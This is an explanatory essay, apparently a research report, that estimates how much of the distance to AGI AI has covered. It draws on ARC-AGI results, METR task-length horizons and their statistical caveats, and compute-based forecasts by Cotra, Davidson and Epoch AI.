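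Khoja and Hiscott examined the missing points ability by ability. They expect ordinary engineering to supply most of them, but think long-term memory needs one breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The two lines give dates just before these. In a later note on their essay, Khoja reported being more confident in the forecast after seeing newer models.

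Measures with more data can at least show whether the pace has changed. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which the best model's score rose from 126 in March 2023 to 153 in November 2025 and 162 in June 2026. The score rose about 0.8 points a month in the first period and 1.4 in the second, but the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain part of the difference. No score on the index is defined as AGI, so the index can't show how much of the distance is left.

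### ARC-AGI: tests that AI keeps solving

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns, which he equates with intelligence. Each puzzle usually shows three to five pairs of small coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by reflecting each shape across a red line. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell correct. The puzzles need no specialised knowledge, so knowing many facts helps little.

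*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei et al., 2026) reports that AI stayed below 20% on the first version of the ARC test for about five years. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored much higher, at a cost of about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for about $12 per puzzle. Meanwhile, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had released a second version with puzzles that combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on the context. The third version consists of simple video games in which the player has to work out the controls and the goal without instructions.

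| Version | Released | Earlier AI score | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | Below 20% until 2024 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 18% (GPT-5 Pro) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2025 (preview), March 2026 (full) | 0.43% (GPT-5.5) | 100% |

The GPT-6.2 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* page, and the GPT-5.5 score comes from its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026). In February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues found that every kind of AI system did two to three times worse on the second version of ARC-AGI than on the first, and concluded that AI had a fundamental limitation in combining rules. By November, several models had scored above 90% on both versions.

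Charts of ARC-AGI usually put people at 100%, but that is a group result. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that between two and ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and at least two solved it. Vahdati and colleagues report that the average person scored 60%. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 68.8% by February 2026, so AI passed the average tester while the charts still showed it more than 30 points below the 100% human mark.

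GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, in September 2026, depended heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with what it calls a Provider Adapter. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting.

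Most of the 37-point gap therefore seems to come from whether Astra could retain its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also tests every company's model under the same conditions. But human players remember their reasoning between moves, so the adapter arguably allows a fairer comparison with people.

Astra's 99.9% is a poor basis for comparison with older models, though. Many reports set it beside the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored two months earlier, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

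ARC Prize also measured how efficiently Astra learned by comparing the number of actions it took with a human baseline. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and the baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it. Astra was therefore compared with the more successful players. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure for longer.

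Even so, ARC Prize stated that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that solving the test would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test covers only one part of AGI and that there may never be a single test for all of it. The kind of reasoning tested by the ARC-AGI puzzles accounts for four of the 100 points in the AGI score.

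A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't mean that AI has covered 100% of the distance. ARC Prize builds each version around tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so scores start near zero again even though AI hasn't become worse. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself. Few people could pass such tests, so the next version may no longer use ordinary human performance as its end point.

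### A profile instead of one number

Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework avoids the problem of weights because it gives no total score. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They also list two faculties that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition.

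They propose testing a system on many tasks for each faculty, using questions that have never been public and having a third party check the results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. A system might be at the 99th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning, and the profile would report both scores instead of averaging them.

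Burnell and colleagues think a system that scores below the median person on even one of ten faculties would probably struggle with at least some real-world work. They think a system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

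The framework can't yet show how far AI has come, because the paper profiles only imaginary systems. Good tests are lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many tests for other faculties are public, so the answers may have been in the models' training data. The largest gap in the AGI score is also in learning and memory, so the missing tests matter more than one would expect from their number.

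### Claims that AGI has arrived

In April 2026, Greg Brockman estimated that AI was 70–80% of the way to AGI. That is close to the AGI score of about 65% that both lines through the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 give for that month. By September he thought AI had reached 100%, which would mean a gain of four to six points a month, while the AGI score had been rising by one point a month. Because Brockman never gave a scale, we can't tell whether AI improved that quickly or his idea of AGI changed.

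Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". Fortune (2026) noted that he had made a similar claim on a podcast in March, days after Google DeepMind published its framework. The September post congratulated OpenAI on Astra and pointed out that the company had trained it on Nvidia chips. According to The Next Web (2026), Huang was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. That company and Nvidia both profit from the belief that more chips lead to AGI. Huang could still be right, but his post contained no evidence beyond Astra's existence.

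The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, checked both men's claims against the tests that researchers have proposed. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that the field has no generally accepted test. For Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, the society relied on results from earlier GPT models. Other proposals include the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the Employment Test, in which machines have to do the jobs people are paid for. Astra's makers have published its scores for software and science, but researchers haven't directly tested it on several of the other abilities that the proposed tests cover.

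The results that exist vary widely. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems), 72.6% on a test of using ordinary computer programs, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects). None of these percentages measures the share of the way to AGI, because the tests are not equally hard for people. Most people would score close to zero on FrontierMath, so a perfect score is far beyond ordinary human ability, while most office workers use computer programs all day.

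The AGI Society also separates what Astra can do from what OpenAI's systems can do together. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra put it into a form a computer can check. The result is evidence of how far AI has come, but it doesn't show that Astra alone has the same range of abilities as the systems together.

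Gary Marcus, a co-author of the AGI score, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed to a different test he had devised with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. It has ten very different tasks, and the two consider success on eight of them strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and that Marcus already had a definition he could have used. Astra has no published result on the AGI score.

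## How far does the length of tasks AI can finish put us from AGI?

Every test score has a maximum, and once the best models come close to it, researchers have to write a harder test and start measuring progress again. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, a scale with no maximum. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts that the AI will succeed half the time. We can place today's models and possible end points on this scale and count the doublings between them.

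The two hours in a two-hour time horizon is how long the task takes people, not how long the AI works, and it is used only to measure the task's difficulty. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to training a program that sorts examples into categories. Each task comes with written instructions and an automatic check of the result.

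METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR typically had about four human attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

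Next, each AI attempts every task six times, with software that lets it run programs and use other tools. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve to each AI's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the AI succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, and each doubling of the task's length lowers it by β. At a success rate of 50% the log-odds are zero, and at 80% they are ln 4, because the odds are four to one. Solving for t gives the two horizons that METR publishes:

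t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

t₈₀ = 2^((α − ln 4)/β)

For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's first results for GPT-5 as a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Fitting the curve to these two points gives an α of about 4.0 and a β of about 0.56. On this curve, GPT-5 would succeed at about 66% of one-hour tasks, 26% of eight-hour tasks and 9% of 40-hour tasks.

### The record from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

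GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). By early 2026 the best models had reached several hours:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
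| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | |

The figures from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from the January task set, on which GPT-5 did better than on the first set. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly drawing a random selection from its tasks and results and recalculating the horizon each time. A wide interval means the estimated horizon depends heavily on which tasks are in the set.

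METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added tasks far longer than any in the original set, as well as open-ended tasks that require judgement, on which models remain weaker. The work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The calculations below treat this round number as a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

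METR first found in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the January 2026 task set, it found a long-run doubling time of 196 days, or about six and a half months, but only 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The latest figure, which Faisal also takes from The Information, is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is between METR's two recent estimates, so it supports the faster pace of the past few years but doesn't show a further speed-up.

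The choice of tasks affects these rates. On METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. When METR changed the set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The trend became steeper even though most of the models used to calculate it were the same.

Even so, the seven-month rate no longer fits the whole record well. GPT-2 appeared in early 2019, about 90 months before GPT-6 Astra. Doubling every seven months would have raised the horizon from 2 seconds to only about four hours by September 2026. It reached 40 hours, which required doubling every 5.6 months on average.

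### The doublings that remain

Forty hours is 72,000 times as long as 2 seconds, which makes about 16 doublings. None of the usual definitions of AGI specifies a length of task, so we have to choose an end point to see how many doublings remain. A month's work, about 167 hours, is a project that a company might give to a new employee. A work year is 2,000 hours, and a 40-year career is 80,000 hours, about as much time as anyone could spend on a single task. The share covered on a logarithmic scale is then:

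share covered = log₂(40 hours / 2 seconds) / log₂(end point / 2 seconds)

| End point | Doublings left | Share covered, logarithmic | Share covered, linear | Months left at 3.6 per doubling | Months left at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work month | 2.1 | 89% | 24% | 7 | 14 |
| Work year | 5.6 | 74% | 2% | 20 | 40 |
| 40-year career | 11.0 | 60% | 0.05% | 39 | 77 |

The share of the distance covered differs between the logarithmic and linear scales for the same reason as in the example of the video's viewers. The final doubling, from 1,000 to 2,000 hours, would add 25 times as many hours to task length as all the progress since GPT-2.

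The months in the table count from September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. At the recent rate, AI would be able to finish tasks that take a person a month by spring 2027, and tasks that take a working year by spring 2028. The choice of end point matters a great deal here too, because a career is almost nine doublings longer than a month, which adds 32 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

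The original Transformer can't be placed on this scale, because it could only translate and would have failed METR's tasks of any length. Extending the seven-month doubling trend back from GPT-2 to June 2017 gives a hypothetical horizon of about a quarter of a second. Starting there instead of at GPT-2 would add three doublings to the distance covered, but would raise the share of the distance to a work-year horizon only from 74% to 77%.

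### Whether every doubling is the same step

Counting doublings makes sense as a measure of distance only if each one is a similar advance in ability. METR's curve has this assumption built into it, because it treats difficulty as rising in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve f:

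ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The curve f in effect converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for an AI. It is the same for every AI and takes whatever shape best fits the data, except that it can never slope downwards.

In METR's set of tasks, the relationship between a task's length and its difficulty for an AI is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat, so half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult than two-minute ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

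To check whether the flexible curve was fitting noise, the two statisticians repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them from the rest. Their curve did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy they used. Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The two methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest systems, so the correction mostly affects the middle of the record.

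It still affects the share covered. The stretch from 2 to 30 minutes accounts for 3.9 of the 16 doublings since GPT-2. The most severe correction possible is to count that stretch as no progress. AI would then have covered 12.2 of the 17.9 doublings needed to reach a work year, or 68% instead of 74%.

Future doublings are harder to correct for. The longest tasks in the data take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond that. Between a week and a year, difficulty could level off again, in which case AI would cross that range quickly, or it could rise steeply, in which case crossing it would take years.

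Their analysis also gives some reason to trust METR's trend. The term α in the formula directly estimates each AI's ability, and after rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore show accurately how ability has grown, even where the hours on its vertical axis are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Neither their method nor METR's uses release dates to estimate the horizons, so the curve-fitting can't have created the regular pattern over time.

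### Errors in the human times

METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although it is often based on a few attempts or an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time for the length of tasks AI can finish changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

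The horizons themselves were less stable. If METR's human times are all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would change every model's horizon by the same factor, so the doubling time would stay the same. But the distance to a fixed end point, such as a task that takes a person a work year, would change by 1.2 doublings, so the share of that distance already covered could be anywhere from 70% to 78%.

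METR also averages only the successful human attempts, which tends to make hard tasks look quicker than they are. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failed attempts, horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

The doubling time could also be biased, because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR's figures show, and horizons would have been growing faster than the chart indicates. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

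### Running out of long tasks

These measurements became much less precise as models improved. The January task set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR (2026) wrote that the error had historically been about a factor of two in each direction and was larger for recent models. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

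Estimating a model's time horizon requires tasks it fails as well as tasks it solves. If a model can solve nearly all the tasks, its horizon might be just beyond the longest of them or far beyond it, and the results would look much the same. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. With so few tasks still too hard for the model, one or two results could change the estimate a lot, which is why its interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

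Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to predict the growth in task length. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median prediction for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. After the result for Opus 4.6 in February, Cotra raised the prediction to more than 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week lies between the two predictions.

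The longer tasks in the November update should help distinguish the strongest models, but they are expensive to make. To time four people on a month-long task, METR would have to pay for four months of skilled work, and some of those people might fail the task. Expert estimates are cheaper, but using them for most of the long tasks would make the scale depend on opinion at the task lengths that matter most for AGI.

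### The gap between 50% and 80% reliability

Few employers would keep someone who failed half of their assignments, so the 80% horizon may be closer to what AGI requires. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon, a gap of about 2.5 doublings. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates. If this continues, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% would delay each milestone by about nine months at the recent growth rate, or 17 months at the older one.

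If GPT-6 Astra has the same gap as GPT-5, it would complete tasks of about seven hours 80% of the time. If GPT-2's horizon shrinks in the same proportion, AI has still covered 16 doublings, but eight remain before it reaches a work year, so the share covered falls from 74% to 67%.

Requiring a higher success rate moves the end point further away. On GPT-5's fitted curve, a 99% success rate corresponds to tasks of about 30 seconds, eight doublings below the 50% horizon. That figure is only an illustration, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of faulty tasks could distort the result.

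Requiring perfection would be unfair, since the professionals METR hired also failed some of their tasks. An AI with a 50% success rate also often gets the same result each time it repeats a task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 systems. In 83% of cases, an AI's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

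Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks an AI can do, rather than how its results vary between attempts at the same task. Someone who knows which tasks those are can get much more reliable work from a model than its average success rate suggests. But rerunning the model after a failure helps less than that average would imply.

### From METR's tasks to other work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, unlike most paid work. The professionals who provide the human times also start each task without knowing the project. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, who may need two hours for something an experienced colleague could do much faster. A 40-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can do a week of an established employee's work.

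METR also found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. Similarly, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, maintainers of the real software projects used in the SWE-bench problem set rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed the automatic tests, because the code was poor quality or broke the project's conventions.

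METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field in which AI's horizon is a thousand times shorter than in software would be ten doublings behind. At the recent rate, it would take three years to reach software's current horizon.

For some kinds of work, how long a task takes people is a poor predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR, which found only a weak relationship between the two in tests of video understanding, and Matthias Mertens and colleagues, who found the same for a broad range of tasks across the economy. If an AI is about as likely to fail a ten-minute task as a ten-hour one, it has no meaningful time horizon.

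Models may also be improving fastest on the tasks that METR measures. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, pointed out that only 14 tasks fell within the range of lengths that mattered most for the models of the time. Most of them were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning problems, which OpenAI had said it was training its coding models to solve. Developers have commercial reasons to want these skills, so the post doesn't accuse them of training for METR's chart. But progress on the chart may still be faster than progress on work that models haven't been trained to do.

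OpenAI and Google have begun to measure how well their models do on research tasks that employees actually give them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these results with the models' horizons on METR's scale, which he estimated from their scores on Epoch AI's index. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as those Google measured on its own.

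A factor of 33 is about five doublings, nearly the whole distance from a work week to a work year. Naam gives a larger gap for the best models of September 2026. Their estimated horizon on METR's scale is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which puts the internal figure at about 12 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, 12 minutes is only 39% of the way from GPT-2's 2 seconds to a work year. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the 2 seconds is a 50% horizon and the 12 minutes is an 80% horizon.

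The 26.7-hour figure may well be too high. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours. If its 80% horizon is 5.5 times shorter, as GPT-5's was, then its 80% horizon is about seven hours and the gap is about 36-fold, close to Naam's comparison of individual models. Another objection, which Naam acknowledges, is that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth were, no system could reach 80%.

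If horizons on real work double as quickly as those on METR's tasks, even a 36-fold gap would delay progress by only about 19 months at the recent rate. Naam argues that they double more slowly. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's extrapolated trend. Four months is a short period, but if the difference lasts, the estimates in the table of remaining months apply to tasks like METR's and are far too low for work in general.

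### Whether AGI needs a horizon of a year

The calculations so far assume that an AI would have to complete a year-long task as a single piece of work. Cotra doubts that many such tasks exist. Fixing one failing test in a program takes about an hour, and several people couldn't usefully share the work because each step depends on the one before. But in a month-long project, one programmer can build the checkout page of an online shop while another builds the system that tracks its stock. Projects that take years of labour nearly always consist of smaller pieces.

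METR applies this reasoning when it chooses tasks. It would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them at once. If most large projects can be divided similarly, an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out.

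GPT-6 Astra would then need only one more doubling in task length, plus about 2.5 more to raise its reliability from 50% to 80%. Those roughly 3.5 doublings would take about a year at the recent rate and two years at the older one. On this view, AGI would not require most of the doublings between tasks that take a work week and tasks that take a career.

Cotra thinks dividing long projects into smaller pieces probably won't work completely. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it in ways that written plans don't capture. Dividing a six-month project into pieces clear enough to complete without that understanding might take two months. Many jobs also depend on what someone has learned over months with the same colleagues and customers, and GPT-5 scored zero on the part of the AGI score that measures storing new long-term memories.

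A colleague of Cotra's at METR has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that takes one person a year but a team two weeks would then count as a two-week task. This would bring many end points closer, but team time would be even harder to measure because METR would have to hire whole teams.

Cotra's example of a task that might really take a year is a mathematician working on a hard conjecture until a breakthrough comes. AI has since solved problems of that kind, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for far longer than a year. In parts of mathematics, AI may already be able to finish tasks that would take a person longer than a career, but on some of OpenAI's everyday research work, its limit is still tasks that take a person minutes or hours.

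## What do computing power and prediction error show?

We can learn little about the 2017 Transformer from test scores and time horizons, because it would have scored close to zero on both. Training compute gives a longer record, because we know roughly how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) were used to train the 2017 model and some recent ones. But nobody knows how much compute AGI will take, and several researchers' estimates differ by many factors of ten.

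### From 2017 to 2026 in factors of ten

The big model in the 2017 paper took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. Companies rarely publish this number now, so outsiders estimate it from the chips used and the length of the training run. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that pace, the largest run would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ by the end of 2026, though this extrapolation could easily be several times too high or too low.

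If that estimate is right, training compute has grown by a factor of about 170 million since the Transformer, or 8.2 factors of ten. That is more than sevenfold a year, well above the usual fourfold, because the Transformer was a small training run even for 2017. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind published that year, used roughly 10,000 times as much compute. Measured from AlphaGo Zero, the growth would be only about four factors of ten.

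Effective compute also counts improvements in algorithms. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates: 1.5 for the computing power a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10, so effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

For the period since the Transformer, the calculation is:

compute: 4 × 10²⁷ / 2.3 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁸

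methods: 3^9.5 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁴

effective compute: 1.7 × 10⁸ × 3.4 × 10⁴ ≈ 6 × 10¹²

That is nearly 13 factors of ten. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that methods improve sixfold a year, which would bring the total to between 15 and 16. Multiplying the two growth factors is approximate, because the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale.

A factor of ten in effective compute doesn't correspond to any fixed gain in ability. Genewein and colleagues consider two extremes. If each equal step in ability requires multiplying compute by the same factor, exponential growth in compute improves ability only at a steady rate. If ability is proportional to compute, ability grows exponentially too. They don't think anyone can say yet which is closer to the truth.

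### Estimates from brains and from jobs

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, the best-known attempt to set an end point, used biology as a guide. Its target was "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra started from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, with a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. A person reaches 30 after about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain takes about 10²⁴ operations to learn what an adult knows.

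But a newborn's brain is already the product of evolution, and AI developers may have to reproduce some of that work. Cotra estimated that all animal nervous systems together performed about 10²⁵ operations a second for about 10¹⁶ seconds, a total of 10⁴¹, or 10¹⁷ times the lifetime figure. Cotra gave the lifetime figure a weight of 5% and the evolution figure 10%, and put most of the rest on estimates between them. For those, Cotra assumed a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and extrapolated from existing networks how much data it would take to train. Combining the weighted estimates with forecasts of spending and chip prices, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by about 2050 at 50%. Two years later, Cotra revised the date to about 2040.

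Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use their operations so differently that the amount one needs is very weak evidence of the amount the other needs. He pointed out that Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010. The lifetime figure now looks too low as an end point, as Cotra had expected, because GPT-4 used about 20 times as much compute and got 27% on the AGI score. GPT-4's result isn't evidence against the higher figures.

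In 2023, Tom Davidson, who worked at the same foundation as Cotra, estimated the gap between the first economically important AI, which he took to be one that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and an AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that, with 2022 methods, the first would take 10³² operations and the second 10³⁶.

The gap is large because AI tends to be much better at some tasks than at others. If every task became possible at about the same level of compute, the gap would be close to zero. Davidson's best guess was that crossing it would take three years, with a 10% chance of less than three months and a 20% chance of more than ten years.

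Davidson's lower threshold now looks too high. Matching today's largest training run with 2022 methods would take about 6 × 10²⁹ operations, and his threshold of 10³² is nearly 200 times higher. Yet Greg Brockman's impression was that AI could do about 80% of a user's tasks by the end of 2025. Even if the true share across all cognitive work is only 20%, AI passed the lower threshold with far less compute than Davidson expected. His higher threshold could still be right, and if so, the gap between the two is wider than he thought.

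### Scaling laws and the Direct Approach

Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", also from 2023, starts from a scaling law and makes no comparisons with biology. Like the law Ho and colleagues used to study algorithmic progress, it predicts a model's average error L from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on.

In 2022 the DeepMind team behind Chinchilla, a language model, estimated the constants in this law, including an unavoidable error E of 1.69. If a developer divides training compute C between parameters and text in the best way, the law reduces to

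L ≈ 1.69 + 1,070 / C^0.154

Ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the avoidable error, and halving it takes about 90 times as much. (Gundlach and colleagues' much smaller experiments gave a flatter slope.)

The avoidable error, L − E, also measures how easily an ideal judge could tell the model's writing from a person's. This judge knows exactly how likely a person and the model each are to write any given token. Each token of a text written by a person raises the log of the judge's odds that a person wrote it by L − E on average. To reach odds of ten to one, the judge needs about 2.3 / (L − E) tokens, since ln 10 is about 2.3.

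Epoch AI argues that a model that could write a 10,000-token research paper without the ideal judge reaching those odds could do whatever the people who write such papers do, at least in writing, because any difference in ability would eventually show in the text. Real judges are much worse than the ideal one. If they need 50 times as much text, a model could fool them with an avoidable error of 0.0115, which by the formula takes about 2 × 10³² operations, compared with about 3 × 10⁴³ to fool the ideal judge.

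Epoch AI presents its results as an upper bound, since a machine might do research well without writing like a person. The bound is very sensitive to the constants used. In 2024 some of the same researchers found errors in the Chinchilla team's fit and published new constants, including an E of 1.82. With those, deceiving the human judge takes about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 200 times fewer than with the original constants. Both curves fit existing models tolerably well, but they give different results when extended far beyond any model that anyone had trained.

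### How the share covered changes

Cotra's figures assume 2020 methods, and the others assume 2022 methods. To compare them with today's position, we can convert the compute used for the 2017 model and the largest current training run into the equivalent compute for each of those years, assuming methods improve threefold a year.

| End point | Operations needed | Share covered, logarithmic | Factors of ten left |
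|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, one human lifetime | 10²⁴ | passed | none |
| Direct Approach, human judge, 2024 constants | 10³⁰ | 97% | 0.4 |
| Davidson, 20% of cognitive tasks | 10³² | 85% | 2.3 |
| Direct Approach, human judge, 2022 constants | 2 × 10³² | 83% | 2.6 |
| Davidson, all cognitive tasks | 10³⁶ | 67% | 6.3 |
| Cotra, all of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 55% | 10.3 |
| Direct Approach, ideal judge, 2022 constants | 3 × 10⁴³ | 48% | 13.7 |

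At tenfold growth a year, the last column is also the number of years left. The shares vary less than the dates do, since every row includes the same 13 factors of ten already covered. By this measure, "between half and nearly all of the way" could mean anything from a few months to almost 14 years left. On a linear scale, the shares are tiny for most end points. For example, AI has less than a millionth of the effective compute that Davidson estimates full automation requires.

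An error in the estimate of today's compute affects the share covered much less than the choice of end point does. If the largest current run used 4 × 10²⁶ operations instead of the estimated 4 × 10²⁷, the share of the distance to full automation covered so far would fall from 67% to 62%.

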